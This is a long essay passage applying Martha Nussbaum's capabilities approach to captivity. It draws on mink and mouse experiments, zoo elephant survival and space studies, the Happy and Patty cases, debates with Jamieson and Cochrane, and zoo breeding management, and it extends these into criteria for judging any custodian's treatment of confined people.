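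Researchers can test what matters to animals by making them work for it. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) did this with American mink in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*. Wild mink patrol one to four kilometres of territory and hunt partly in water, while farmed mink live in wire cages less than a metre long. Defenders of fur farming argued that the farmed animals' excellent health and breeding showed they had adapted. Farmers had bred mink for over seventy generations, and the mink in the experiment had never encountered open water.

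*The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, the manuscript of the paper, describes an experiment with eight male and eight female mink. Each lived alone in an ordinary farm cage with access to seven compartments of similar size. One led to a pool 1.5 metres long, half a metre wide and 20 centimetres deep. Five others contained, respectively, a raised platform, a second nest site, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and novel objects such as traffic cones, which the researchers changed every day. The seventh was empty, in case the mink only wanted more room. The researchers put weights of up to 1.25 kilograms on the one-way entrance doors and recorded every visit.

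The pool came first on all four measures of value. The mink spent the most effort on it in total, pushed the heaviest weights to reach it and reduced their visits least as the door got heavier. The pool also had the highest consumer surplus, an economist's measure of how much more something is worth to a buyer than its price. Nielsen and colleagues also report that, with doors weighing up to 3 kilograms, the most the mink would push averaged 2.06 kilograms for food, 2.00 for the pool and 1.28 for the toys.

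The researchers then denied seven males and seven females access to the pool, the second nest site, the empty compartment and the food, each for 24 hours. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in the animals' urine by an average of 50% without food and 34% without the pool. It did not rise when they lost the second nest site or the empty compartment. The team reported no significant difference between the effects of losing food and the pool, but could have missed one with only fourteen animals.

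Another experiment, by Steffen Hansen and a colleague, tested substitution. Mink pressed a lever to earn two minutes with either a running wheel or a small pool, and they worked about equally hard for each. But mink with free use of a wheel did not use it more when water took more work to get, as they should have if a wheel could stand in for water. A zoo could adapt this test by giving a tiger free use of the ball and seeing whether it worked less hard for a chance to search for food.

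Vinke, Hansen and colleagues (2008), including Cooper, who helped run the original experiment, interpret the mink evidence differently in *To swim or not to swim*. They ask, "can you miss what you do not know?" and conclude that swimming water is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation rather than an innate need. Mink that have never had swimming water do not consistently pace more than mink that have it. Shutting a familiar door may be stressful whatever lies behind it. In a later experiment, mink scrabbled to reach a blocked bath but showed no significant hormonal response.

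Losing water may even be worse than never having had it. Nielsen and colleagues report that mink that grew up with a water bowl and then went without it for four months performed more repetitive behaviour and chewed their fur more than mink that had never had one. If the only aim is to prevent distress, it may well be kindest never to let mink discover water, but that is also how one would produce the contented dolphin. The original experiment shows that farmed mink will work hard to use water once they can, and for Nussbaum that is evidence of a missing opportunity, even if they suffered little before they had access.

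Individual mink also differ greatly in how much they swim. Fourteen of the forty in one study never entered the bath, while in another the number of swims in 24 hours ranged from 0 to 177. Vinke and colleagues think this variation matters when deciding whether swimming is a need, since every member of a species should show an essential behaviour. It matters less when deciding whether swimming is a capability, since a mink can have the opportunity to swim without using it. Time spent on an activity is also a poor guide to its value. Young female mink in one study swam for about two minutes a day, but most people average much less time than that voting and still value being able to vote.

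The result of an effort test can depend on what the animal can see or smell. In *Is out of sight out of mind*, Warburton and Mason (2003) tested six mink's motivation to reach food, a bath, a toy and social contact when these were either close enough to sense or distant and behind screens. Food ranked first in both conditions, but the mink were less motivated to reach the toy when it was screened. Only the maximum effort they would make was unaffected. A custodian could therefore reduce an animal's demand for something by keeping it out of sight.

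Simple choice tests have similar limits. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages*, found that hens showed no preference between a battery cage and a larger indoor pen, perhaps because the two seemed alike to them. They clearly preferred an outside run, but past experience strongly affected the choice. Hens from battery cages preferred the run only after getting used to it, so a judge who watched only their first choices could have thought they liked the cage.

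### Free-living animals, open gates and witnesses

Free-living animals can show whether an activity provided in captivity appeals to members of their species that have other things to do. Wild mice run in wheels, for example, although many scientists suspected that caged mice do so only because captivity has disturbed them. In *Wheel running in the wild*, Meijer and Robbers (2014) put one wheel in a green urban area and another among dunes closed to the public, where mice could come and go freely. Over the first two years or so, they recorded 734 runs by mice at the urban site and 232 in the dunes. After they stopped putting out food at the urban site, fewer animals came, but the share of visits that included running rose by 42%.

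Wheel running is therefore more than a symptom of captivity, and mice seem to value it for its own sake. But the wild mice also had a whole field, so their running doesn't show that a wheel makes up for a small cage. Using a wheel doesn't always show interest in it either, since a few slugs also turned the wheel, some perhaps by accident.

Comparing species can suggest what captives lack. *Stereotypic route tracing in captive Carnivora is predicted by species-typical home range* linked pacing in captive carnivores to the size of their natural range and to how they hunt. In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) used records of infant deaths covering 13,518 animals and of pacing in 456, and traced both problems to a roaming way of life. A ball on a rope doesn't meet an animal's need to roam. But these are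 patterns across species, so they can't establish what a particular tiger needs, and an animal that doesn't pace is not necessarily well. Once a custodian holds every member of a kind, there are also no free-living members left to compare them with, only records.

When residents are free to leave, whether they come back is evidence about the arrangement as a whole. Nussbaum visited a bird sanctuary outside Wellington, New Zealand, where a high barrier keeps out rats and cats but the birds can leave to look for food elsewhere. If birds regularly fly out and come back, that is good evidence that the sanctuary suits them. It would not be evidence about a kiwi, which cannot fly and would be kept in by the barrier.

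The judge therefore has to ask who could use the exit and what they would lose by leaving. Suppose a government unlocks the gates of a settlement but gives food only to those who stay. The gate is then like a heavily weighted door in the mink experiment, and people may stay only because they need to eat. They may also have lost the skills to live elsewhere, or have no relatives left outside. An exit is most informative when some people leave without unbearable hardship and are free to return, because those who return can compare the two lives.

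People who have lived under both conditions can also say what changed, which no animal can. Plenty Coups and Pretty Shield had lived among the Crow before and after the buffalo disappeared, while their grandchildren knew only the later life. Such witnesses have biases. A chief may remember the old life more fondly than someone of low rank, everyone was younger then, and those who escaped a settlement may differ from those who never tried. A judge should hear from people of different ranks and ask about particular things, such as who decided where to camp. After about a lifetime nobody can describe the earlier conditions from memory, so a judge should collect testimony early, while witnesses can still contradict the custodian.

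### Elections, jobs and companions

Substitutes for human capabilities can be harder to recognise, because people describe them in the same words as the real thing. Suppose the residents of a settlement elect a council every year, with real candidates and an honest count, but the custodian ignores the council's decisions. The residents pass if the capability is defined as taking part in elections, but Nussbaum's stricter wording requires effective participation. A judge can look for times when the custodian complied with a vote it opposed on something important. If the custodian says that real power would let residents hurt one another, that might justify banning some decisions, but hardly all of them.

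It also matters whether the residents know that the council is powerless. If they do, they can at least decide whether it is worth their time, as an amateur debating society might be. If the custodian has deceived them, they are closer to people in Nozick's experience machine, because they enjoy the feeling of governing themselves without actually doing so.

Work without effects is harder to detect with Nussbaum's list. Clerks who solve difficult filing problems with colleagues they respect might have both the practical reason and the mutual recognition that the list includes under work, even if a machine discards the files every night. The judge could stop the work for a month and see whether anyone except the clerks noticed. An amateur potter loses nothing if nobody needs her cups, because she knows this and makes them anyway. But the clerks wrongly believe that other people depend on them,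 and for many people, being needed is much of the point of a job.

Simulated companions may offer real comfort, especially to someone who is ill or alone at night. But affiliation includes being able to imagine another's situation, and a program that feels nothing has no situation to imagine. A person may reasonably want such a companion as well as friends. To check whether the companion is replacing friends, a judge can adapt the test that gave mink free use of a running wheel, and see whether people who can talk to the companion at any hour still make difficult journeys to see their sisters and friends. If they do, the companion has not replaced those relationships. If they have stopped, the judge needs to find out whether they prefer the companion or the custodian has made the journeys too hard.

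## Nussbaum's verdicts on zoos and the evidence on elephants

Nussbaum has judged zoos several times since 2006, and her verdicts have become more specific. She is firmest about elephants. Zoos, logging camps and field biologists have kept records on elephants for decades, so her judgement can be compared with a good deal of evidence.

### From a comparison to a test

In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum thought that many animals would do better in an imaginative, well-kept zoo than in the wild, at least while the wild was so dangerous and short of food. Tigers threatened by poachers were one example. But she thought it would be bad if all animals ended up in zoos, completely dependent on human arrangements, because running their own lives is part of how animals flourish.

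By 2017 Nussbaum counted the confinement of apes and elephants among the serious harms that people do to animals. She went further in a March 2022 essay for The New York Review of Books, writing that elephants and whales "can never be ethically kept in captivity". One reason is that they need so much space. She describes elephants as walking hundreds of miles in large herds led by females, and says that whales need wide expanses of open ocean.

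Her other reason is that these animals learn how to live from their group. Female orcas stop having calves in their forties but can live into their eighties, and scientists think the older females pass on knowledge the group needs. An aquarium that takes a young orca from its family separates it from the animals it would learn from. Nussbaum compares Tilikum, the captive orca who killed his trainer, with children who grew up without human care.

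In the same essay, Nussbaum's general test for captivity is whether animals can "exercise their characteristic activities in attractive and typical surroundings". She thinks many fish could pass it, as could most smaller animals if they have plenty of room and can interact as their kind does. Some birds could too, and she says parrots are content to live in pairs. Most zoo apes fail because they lack their normal social life, but she approves of the chimpanzee colony at Arnhem in the Netherlands, where a large group lives on an island without cages.

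The Arnhem colony belongs to a public zoo, so Nussbaum can't be objecting to zoos as such. Its island covers less than a hectare, whereas a wild chimpanzee community ranges over at least several square kilometres. Since she does not let good company make up for a lack of movement, she must think a chimpanzee needs only a small part of its wild range. She says an elephant's social life itself requires a vast expanse of land, but someone who studies wild chimpanzees might say much the same of them, and the essay doesn't explain why she treats the two species differently.

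Nussbaum's 2023 book leaves open the possibility that some captivity is acceptable. According to *Justice for Animals*, a critical review of the book from OpenGlobalRights, she argues that zoos can protect animals from hunger, disease and fear, and could benefit them as long as the animals can still behave to a reasonable degree as their species does.

Nussbaum could have held both positions at once, because in 2006 she was comparing zoos with dangerous conditions in the wild, and in 2022 she was asking whether captivity meets a minimum. A tiger in a good zoo may be better off than one that poachers are hunting and still be below the threshold for free movement. Her view of elephants did harden, though.

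### Managed places that Nussbaum approves

Nussbaum thinks that people now control every habitat to some degree, so the choice is between better and worse kinds of management. Her best example, from a New York Review of Books essay that she adapted for the 2023 book, is the bird sanctuary outside Wellington, which she calls a "semi-zoo". New Zealand has almost no native mammals, and its songbirds and flightless birds did not evolve to escape the rats and cats that settlers brought. High netting now protects many acres, and a display at the entrance shows how high a cat can jump. Staff inspect visitors for stray rodents and for food they might give the birds.

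Birds that can fly may leave the sanctuary to look for food. Nussbaum concludes that they are free because people control the space. She admits that the excluded cats and rats will prey on other small animals outside, which makes her approval "questionable". On balance, she still defends the sanctuary because the native birds are so vulnerable.

She also approves of Ala-Archa, a national park in Kyrgyzstan with one zone for hikers, another where animals live undisturbed, and a third where they breed. She suggests that the animals would choose this arrangement if they could speak. This is a guess, while people can observe whether the sanctuary's birds return.

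Her third example concerns how far protection should go. In 2019 a skunk ate the eggs of two piping plovers, a rare shorebird, on a Chicago beach, and the park authority put a stronger enclosure around their nest. Four chicks hatched there in 2021, but predators apparently killed two of them once they could leave the enclosure. Nussbaum thinks the authority was right to protect the nest but probably should not have protected the chicks for longer, because that would have kept them from learning how to be adult plovers. She accepts a serious risk of early death so that the birds can develop the abilities of their species.

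### How long zoo elephants live

Life span seems the easiest item on an elephant's list of capabilities to measure. In 2008 Ros Clubb, Georgia Mason and colleagues compared 786 female elephants in European zoos with 1,089 wild females in Amboseli National Park in Kenya and 2,905 that worked in Myanmar's timber industry. Scientific American's *Data Points* printed the elephants' median life spans, the ages by which half the animals had died. For African elephants the median was 16.9 years in zoos and 56 in Amboseli. For Asian elephants it was 18.9 in zoos and 41.7 in the timber camps.

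The Amboseli figure covers only natural deaths. People frequently kill elephants there, and All About Wildlife's *How Long Do Elephants Live?* explains that including those deaths lowers the median to 36. The zoo median was therefore 30% of the higher wild figure and 47% of the lower one, so the zoos of 2008 did badly by either measure. The lower figure is the right one for asking whether an elephant would have been safer in a zoo. The higher figure is better for setting a threshold, because Nussbaum's list calls for a life of normal length and it would be odd to treat being killed by people as normal for an elephant.

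National Geographic's *Zoo elephants die much earlier than wild ones* reports that young African elephants died at the same rate in zoos as in the wild, but adult females died much earlier in zoos. Among Asian elephants, the death rate for newborns was twice as high in zoos as in Myanmar.

Zoo officials objected that the zoo data went back to the 1960s and that care had since improved. Later work partly supports them. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* follows North American and European zoo elephants from 1910 and finds that adult survival improved in both species. Since 1960 the improvement has been statistically significant for African elephants and nearly so for Asian ones. Survival before age ten has not changed significantly in that time. Zoo elephants now survive better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others.

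In July 2026 the Zoological Society of London (ZSL, 2026) announced more favourable results from a study it had led. Fiona Sach and colleagues used records of more than 3,000 zoo elephants to compare 1960–1992 with 1992–2024. Life expectancy had risen by up to 21% for females and 44% for males. In the later period, zoo elephants survived as well as, and sometimes better than, elephants in Amboseli and Samburu in Kenya and those in Myanmar's timber industry. *ZIMS in Research*, from Species360, which holds the records, links the gains to larger habitats, softer floors, better veterinary care and more attention to social groups. This is plausible, but zoos made many of these changes over the same years, so it is hard to tell which helped.

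The campaign group Born Free, which wants British zoos to stop keeping elephants, disputed what the study showed. Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, notes that estimated life expectancies still range from only 30 years for African males to 40 for Asian females, in some cases half the maximum age of wild elephants. This comparison is unfair because average lifespans are normally well below the maximum. Few people live to 110, but that does not mean most people die too young.

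Lewis's other objections are stronger. The study's figures for wild African elephants include deaths that people caused, and Samburu's elephants had survived less well than comparable populations. The Myanmar elephants are also captive, although they live in forest and can breed with wild elephants. Their handlers tame them at about the age of four, and *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* reports that from age three to four the death rate rises by 55% among males and 66% among females. The wild elephants of Amboseli have no peak in deaths at that age. Except for African males, zoo calves also remain less likely to reach their first birthday than calves in the comparison populations.

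Adult zoo elephants now seem to live about as long as elephants that people hunt or put to work. This is an improvement, and it undermines any claim that a zoo necessarily shortens an elephant's life. But it does not show that zoos meet a threshold based on undisturbed elephants, and their record with calves is still poor.

American zoos often give a median life expectancy of about 45 years for Asian elephants. They normally calculate such figures only for animals that have survived their first year, so this one should not be compared with the 2008 figure of 18.9 years, which infant deaths had lowered.

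### Room and company

The evidence on space is much clearer. *Poor living conditions, stress plague elephants in Korean zoos* (The Korea Times, November 2026) reported on a survey of eight facilities by the campaign group Animal Liberation Wave. Outdoor space ranged from 100 to 4,980 square metres per elephant. The legal minimum is 125 square metres, less than half a tennis court. Wild elephants range over tens or hundreds of square kilometres, and even 10 square kilometres would be about 2,000 times the largest Korean figure. A judge can see that these enclosures fall below the threshold for free movement without knowing exactly where it lies.

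More land would not be enough by itself. Veasey suspected that captive tigers miss the searching and decision-making involved in travel more than they miss the walking. The same may be true of elephants, which in the wild have to find food and water over a large area. *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity*, a review of research, concludes that even zoos with the highest standards have great difficulty providing enough space, suitable groups, foraging, choice and mental challenge.

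In a 2021 report requested by the British government, the Elephant Welfare Group found that adult females in British zoos lived in groups averaging 2.7. Lewis, who cites the report, says wild groups range from 6 to 60. The group also found foot problems in 74% of the elephants and repetitive behaviour in a third. Half the zoos did not let their elephants move freely between indoors and outdoors all year round. *Reproductive cessation and post-reproductive lifespan in Asian elephants and pre-industrial humans* reports that obesity and infertility are common among zoo elephants. Many therefore also fall short on health, and some will never raise a calf.

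These are averages, and some zoos do better. At ZSL's Whipsnade Zoo, Finch, Sach and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare*, found appropriate levels of feeding, little repetitive behaviour and signs of good social relationships. They all gave ZSL as their affiliation, which does not make their observations wrong. But some of their standards are undemanding. For example, they compared the elephants' rest with that of other zoo elephants, which can't show whether zoo elephants in general rest as elephants should. Watching each elephant is still the right way to assess individuals, and few zoos have published as much.

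Zoos hold a small share of captive elephants. *Continuing challenges of elephant captivity* puts the number of captive elephants worldwide at about 17,000, including about 14,000 Asian elephants outside traditional zoos, mostly in temples, logging camps and tourist facilities. Nussbaum's list of capabilities applies equally to the elephants outside zoos.

### Happy and Patty

Dealers took Happy, an Asian elephant, from the wild and brought her to the United States when she was a year old. *Happy the Elephant recognized herself in a mirror* (Peltz, 2026) describes her life at the Bronx Zoo, where she arrived in 1977. In 2005 she became known for a test in which researchers painted an X above her eye. She saw it in a mirror and repeatedly touched it with her trunk, which suggested that she recognised herself.

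Happy lived with other elephants until her last companion died in 2006. The zoo then kept her apart from its two remaining elephants, Patty and Maxine, because it feared they would not get along. She could see, smell and touch them over a barrier. *Save Patty*, by the campaign group Species Unite, compares the outdoor enclosure that Happy and Patty used at separate times to a modest suburban backyard.

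In *Happy the Elephant*, Breheny, the Bronx Zoo's director, denied that Happy was isolated and said that the zoo's care exceeded the standards of the Association of Zoos and Aquariums, which accredits American zoos. When visitors stopped seeing Happy, the zoo's parent organisation, the Wildlife Conservation Society, said in *From the Bronx Zoo Concerning Happy* that she was choosing to stay near her keepers, who gave her more contact and treats. A Massachusetts zoo similarly says that Emily, the only elephant in the state, prefers the company of her human caretakers (LeMoult 2026, *Massachusetts is home to just one living elephant*).

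Both zoos may be right about what their elephants preferred, since an elephant that has spent decades with people may well have grown fond of them. But Happy was choosing between keepers with treats and a yard with no other elephant in it. The zoo could not offer her a herd she got along with, so her choice is not evidence that she would have refused one.

In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project sued to have Happy recognised as a legal person and moved to a sanctuary. It relied on habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. Nussbaum thinks the group is wrong to base animals' claims on their likeness to humans, but she submitted a brief supporting it. She argued from her own theory that Happy should go to an elephant sanctuary, where Happy could move about more and have company. Sanctuaries are fenced, so she was asking only for a better kind of captivity. Yet she cites the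 brief in the 2022 essay that rules out any ethical captivity for elephants. The two positions are compatible if a sanctuary is the least harmful option left for an elephant that can't return to the wild.

New York's highest court ruled against Happy by five votes to two on 14 June 2022 (Fobar 2022, *Happy the elephant is not a person, New York's highest court rules*). One dissenting judge called her captivity "inherently unjust and inhumane". In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court ruled similarly on five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo, holding that habeas corpus protects only persons and that an elephant is not one.

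Both courts decided that this procedure was not open to an elephant, so they had no need to assess the animals' lives, and neither found that the elephants were able to live as elephants do. This is a practical drawback of arguing from personhood. In the whale sonar case, by contrast, an existing statute led the judges to consider directly what the animals could no longer do.

Happy's vets put her down on 26 May 2026, when she was 55. She had arthritis and large, inoperable tumours. She had outlived most zoo elephants and most of those in Myanmar's timber camps, so she reached the threshold for life. In a study of survival she would count as one of the zoo's successes, even though she was below the threshold for affiliation for her last twenty years.

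Patty, at 57, is now the Bronx Zoo's only elephant. Piper (2026), in *The Future of Patty, an Asian Elephant at WCS's Bronx Zoo*, gives the zoo's reasons for hesitating to move her. Preparations would probably take a year or more, and some older elephants have died after transport. Patty has bonded with some elephants but not others, and some old elephants in sanctuaries live alone for medical or behavioural reasons. Zoo staff had visited a sanctuary in Tennessee. In mid-September, Species Unite complained in *Help Us Reach 100,000 Signatures for Patty* that the zoo had made no progress and that Patty was still alone.

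The zoo may be right not to hurry to move Patty, but she lacks the company of other elephants, which an elephant needs, and a judge should record that even if moving her would be too dangerous. The zoo also bears some responsibility for the danger. In 2006 it decided to stop acquiring elephants and said it might move the last one if circumstances were right. That decision means no young elephant will be left alone there as Patty was, but it also made it likely that one of the existing elephants would be. The zoo had twenty years to plan for this, and for much of that time the elephants were younger and probably easier to move.

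### What zoos' defenders can say

Safety is a good argument for zoos. The Amboseli figures imply that killing by people takes 20 years off a female elephant's median life span, and elephants at the Bronx Zoo are protected from this danger. Open country is of no use to an elephant if she dies there at twenty. Nussbaum accepted this kind of reasoning in 2006, and it carries weight under her list of capabilities, which includes life and health.

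Defenders can also point to longer lives among other species. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* finds that mammals generally live longer in zoos than in the wild. The benefit is greatest for animals that breed and die young, because zoos protect them from predators and other dangers. Animals that mature slowly, including elephants, gain less and sometimes live shorter lives. Care has also improved quickly, so judgments based on old data will be unfair to many zoos. According to *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, first-year mortality among zoo seals, sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins fell from 22–51% before 1990, depending on the group, to 8–26% in 2005–2020.

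Zoos have also saved species. In his 1985 essay *Against Zoos*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson granted that without zoo breeding the European bison, Père David's deer and the Mongolian wild horse would be extinct. But he doubted whether the captive horses were still Mongolian wild horses "in any but the thinnest biological sense". Since then conservationists have returned some of the horses to Mongolia, where they breed in the wild. For these horses the zoos met the survival condition, and later generations regained much of their way of life, though the captive generations were deprived of it.

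This defence is much weaker for elephants. Piper explains that the Bronx Zoo is ending its elephant programme partly to put more resources into protecting wild elephants, and that its parent organisation has helped create more than 65 protected areas for them. The organisation evidently thinks it can help save elephants without displaying any.

Good care can make it harder for zoos to preserve a species. In *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026) warn that zoo animals are living longer and their populations are aging. A zoo with limited space then has less room for young animals. Nautilus' *Your favorite zoo animals are getting old* suggests more zoos, more space, or giving the existing space to endangered species. Zoos could also kill older animals, but that would sacrifice individuals for the survival of their group, which Nussbaum's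 theory does not allow.

### Is liberty itself at stake?

Jamieson thinks there is a moral presumption against keeping wild animals in captivity, because captivity mostly prevents them from gathering their own food, forming their own societies and behaving naturally. He argues that most reasonable moral theories support this presumption. Even someone who believes, like Kant, that we have no duties to animals can condemn the character of a person who confines them for no good reason. A zoo can overcome the presumption only by providing an important benefit that is available in no other way.

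Jamieson finds that zoos rarely manage this. He thinks amusement isn't important enough to justify them. On education, he cites a 1979 paper by Stephen Kellert that found zoo visitors knew only slightly more about animals than people who had no interest in them. He wonders whether empty cages, with signs explaining why, might teach more. Few zoos did much research, and research into improving life in zoos is no reason to have them. Breeding endangered species is a better reason, but it supports a few large breeding centres, not city zoos. He also objects to sacrificing "the lower-case gorilla for the upper-case Gorilla", which is close to Nussbaum's position on individuals and species.

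Jamieson's view is attractive partly because it requires the custodian to justify keeping the animal, without requiring proof that the animal has suffered. But he describes the wrong largely as taking animals from their native habitats, and many zoo animals were born in zoos. It is less obvious what a parrot hatched in a good aviary has lost. An elephant's enclosure can fail Nussbaum's test and the aviary can pass it, because the test is based on what each kind of animal needs to do.

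The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane disagrees with both of them. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012), he argues that most animals have no intrinsic interest in liberty. People have this interest because they can form, reflect on and revise their own idea of a good life, so controlling them wrongs them even when they are comfortable. Most animals lack this ability, though some apes and whales may be exceptions. Confinement therefore wrongs most animals only when it causes suffering or death, or damages some other interest. On this view, a zoo that keeps such animals healthy and happy does not wrong them by confining them.

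Cochrane's view explains why few people pity a goldfish in a large pond. It would still condemn many elephant enclosures, since sore feet and repetitive behaviour are signs that the animals are faring badly. He and Nussbaum would disagree about an elephant that was healthy and calm and had company, but lived in a small yard. Nussbaum would say that the elephant was still below the threshold for free movement. She does not think elephants need to reflect on their lives to have a stake in having room to act, because they already act on what they want. The National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011) treats liberty and autonomy as two separate issues that discussions of human imprisonment raise for animals. Cochrane makes liberty depend on a demanding form of autonomy, and this seems the weakest point in his argument. A two-year-old cannot revise a plan of life either, but even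 a cheerful one would lose something by growing up in one room.

He could reply, correctly, that the room will stunt the adult the child would become. But this explains only part of what is wrong, because most of us would still want to let the child out if they had a disease that would kill them before adulthood.

### The objection from adaptability

The OpenGlobalRights reviewer agrees with Nussbaum about what is valuable in animals' lives but argues that her 2023 book can no longer protect it. Nussbaum recommends keeping cats indoors in cities, where cars, viruses and other animals shorten their lives. She accepts that cats value roaming and climbing but thinks they can adapt to life indoors. The reviewer replies that if adapting makes this loss acceptable, a zoo can say that its elephants should adapt too, and it becomes hard to tell an unacceptable intrusion from a change that an animal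 should get used to. The reviewer thinks this leads to "paternalism run wild", with people controlling every animal.

The reviewer overstates the contrast between the book and Nussbaum's earlier work, which seemed to promise a firmer stand against zoos. She already thought in 2006 that many animals would do better in a good zoo. The reviewer's claim that zoo elephants live only a fraction of their normal life span also looks dated after the newer survival studies. But the objection stands despite both points, because Nussbaum's approach was supposed to identify losses that an animal has stopped feeling. If getting used to a loss makes it acceptable, the custodian no longer has to treat the contented dolphin in its pen as a problem.

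Nussbaum has the beginnings of an answer in her essay on predation, where she says that wild predators have not evolved to be educable as dogs and cats have. On this view, adaptability is part of the norm for some species, and a custodian can't create it just by confining an animal for long enough. The argument is convincing for dogs but less so for cats, many of which live successfully without people.

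An animal's adaptation to confinement should count in the custodian's favour only if the animal keeps some form of the capability. An indoor cat that climbs shelves, watches the street and stalks a toy still moves and hunts, though in a smaller way, whereas an elephant that has stopped looking for company has learned to live without it. Protecting birds is also a better reason for keeping cats indoors than the cats' own safety. Preventing harm to others also justified the weighted ball as a substitute for hunting, but an elephant in a larger enclosure poses no comparable threat.

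If life indoors still leaves a cat below the threshold for free movement, Nussbaum cannot excuse this by saying that the cat will live longer, because her own rule forbids such trade-offs. She would have to call it a tragic choice, keep the cat in if that does less harm, and look for ways to give it more freedom, such as a fenced garden. She treats similar conflicts this way, and her judgement about the plover chicks shows that she does not always put safety first. Her theory can answer the objection, but only if she stops treating adaptability as an excuse in its own right.

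Elephants released from captivity offer some evidence on how deep such adaptation goes. *Release From Captivity Allows African Savannah Elephant Movement Patterns to Converge* follows six adult females that had lived at a reserve in Botswana where tourists used to ride elephants. Their keepers began releasing them gradually in 2021. The elephants' movements came to resemble those of wild elephants and of two females that the reserve had released years earlier. One of the six died of old age, and the reserve's staff put down another after an encounter that endangered people. Runwal (2026), in *Elephants can relearn how to live wild after years in captivity*, reports that researchers also found that 11 rehabilitated elephants behaved like wild ones in some ways.

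If elephants take up a wild life again when they have the chance, captivity had kept them from using their abilities without changing what those abilities were. An elephant's getting used to captivity would then not show that it needs less. But the six females in Botswana had spent their days foraging among wild elephants before the release, so they had far less to relearn than an elephant from a city zoo. In August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Last Trio* (2026), campaigners were asking a South African court to send the three elephants at Johannesburg Zoo to a rewilding sanctuary. If the elephants go, tracking collars could show how much of the land they choose to use.

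## Bodily integrity, affiliation and play under a custodian

Prisoners, refugees in camps and many people in care homes already live under conditions that someone else controls. Like a zoo elephant, they may be healthy but unable to go where they want or choose their company. Unlike the elephant, they can tell a judge about these limits. The judge could base questions on three items from Nussbaum's list, bodily integrity, affiliation and play, and answer them by asking the people who live there or by looking at how the place is run.

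| Question | Pass | Failure | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people leave their territory and return? | They go when they like, apart from short, general limits such as a quarantine | They need the custodian's permission, or lose their food or home by leaving | The custodian closes a large area that really is dangerous |
| Are they safe from assault? | Attacks are rare, and victims get help whoever the attacker is | Guards can beat or drug people without consequences | Nobody attacks anyone, because the custodian watches every room |
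| Who decides whether, when and with whom they have children? | They do | The custodian assigns partners, sterilises people or issues permits | The custodian pays people to have more children, or fewer |
| Can they choose their company? | They can seek people out, refuse them and leave them | The custodian sorts people into groups or splits up families | They choose freely among neighbours whom the custodian picked |
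| Can they form institutions? | They can start a union, church or newspaper, even one that opposes the custodian | Every association needs approval | The custodian allows every association but also pays for them all |
| Does the custodian treat them as of equal worth? | The same rules protect residents and staff, and people can turn away visitors and researchers | Some residents rank below others, or people must perform for their keep | The custodian is kind to everyone, but keeps them because it finds them charming |
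| Can they play? | They have free time, and can invent games, change them and stop | They have no time or energy left, or play is compulsory | They love the games, but the custodian designs them all |

### How zoos manage breeding

Zoos treat the animals of a species as one population spread over many sites. According to *Advancing evidence-informed practice in modern zoos*, a zoo association coordinates programmes for more than 500 species in Europe and western Asia. These programmes advise on which animals should breed, which should not and which should move. American zoos do much the same through Breeding and Transfer Plans, which AZA's *Species Survival Plan Programs* describes. *Uncovering challenges to sustainability of AZA Animal Programs* (2019) draws on a database of over 110,000 recommendations that more than 200 American programmes issued between 1999 and 2013.

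One of the main aims is to preserve genetic variation, which planners usually measure with *mean kinship*. The kinship of two animals, *kᵢⱼ*, is the chance that two copies of a gene, one drawn at random from each animal, descend from the same ancestral copy. An animal's mean kinship is its average kinship with all *N* members of the population, itself included: *mkᵢ* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *kᵢⱼ*.

Suppose a population consists of three full siblings and one animal unrelated to them, with no inbreeding. An animal's kinship is 1/2 with itself, 1/4 with a full sibling and 0 with an unrelated animal. Each sibling's mean kinship is then (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and the unrelated animal's is 0.125. Its genes are the rarest, so the programme's managers want it to have the most young. According to *Genomics‐informed management of ex situ populations*, European coordinators give priority to animals with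 low mean kinship and pair them with each other.

Keepers separate animals not chosen to breed or give them contraceptives. Contraceptives can take time to wear off, so the centre described in Saint Louis Zoo's *AZA Reproductive Management Center (RMC)* sends planners data to help them decide how many pairs to recommend. *ZooMonitor Community* mentions that the American gorilla programme puts non-breeding males in all-male groups. Zoos also transfer animals to bring chosen partners together. *White-naped mangabeys’ viable insurance population within European Zoo Network* reports that zoos have moved 68 males and 57 females of this West African monkey since 1994 for better pairing.

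In *Individuals Matter*, the biologist Marc Bekoff calls for an end to captive breeding and to "shipping animals around as mating machines". Some zoos now take an animal's mate preferences into account. In *Social opportunities and mate preference improve breeding success in Caribbean iguanas*, researchers tested which of two possible mates an iguana preferred, but the two were nearly always the programme's top two genetic recommendations. Having this choice is probably an improvement for an iguana. A woman who could choose only between two husbands from an approved list would still be below the threshold, because Nussbaum's bodily integrity item includes choice in reproduction.

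The programme's pairings could give people healthier grandchildren and help a population meet the survival condition, but people would still not get to decide for themselves whether to have children, or with whom. In the example above, the person without relatives would come under the most pressure to have children, and the siblings might not be allowed any. If a custodian puts a contraceptive in the water, even someone who would have stayed childless anyway loses the opportunity to decide.

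Genetic advice is different because the couple can still marry. Dor Yeshorim, an organisation that serves Orthodox Jewish communities, screens young people for Tay-Sachs and other inherited diseases, and tells couples who ask whether their children would be at risk. If parents or matchmakers insist on a good result, it becomes doubtful whether the couple can choose freely, and whoever is judging the case would have to find out what happens to couples who ignore the advice.

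A very small population is a harder case. If only 200 people remained, careless pairing could seriously harm their descendants. The custodian could explain the danger and offer frozen sperm and eggs from people outside the group. If the 200 still refused, a judge might have to report that the custodian had respected their bodily integrity and that the population would probably not last. The custodian might save the population by assigning partners, but that would wrong every adult in it.

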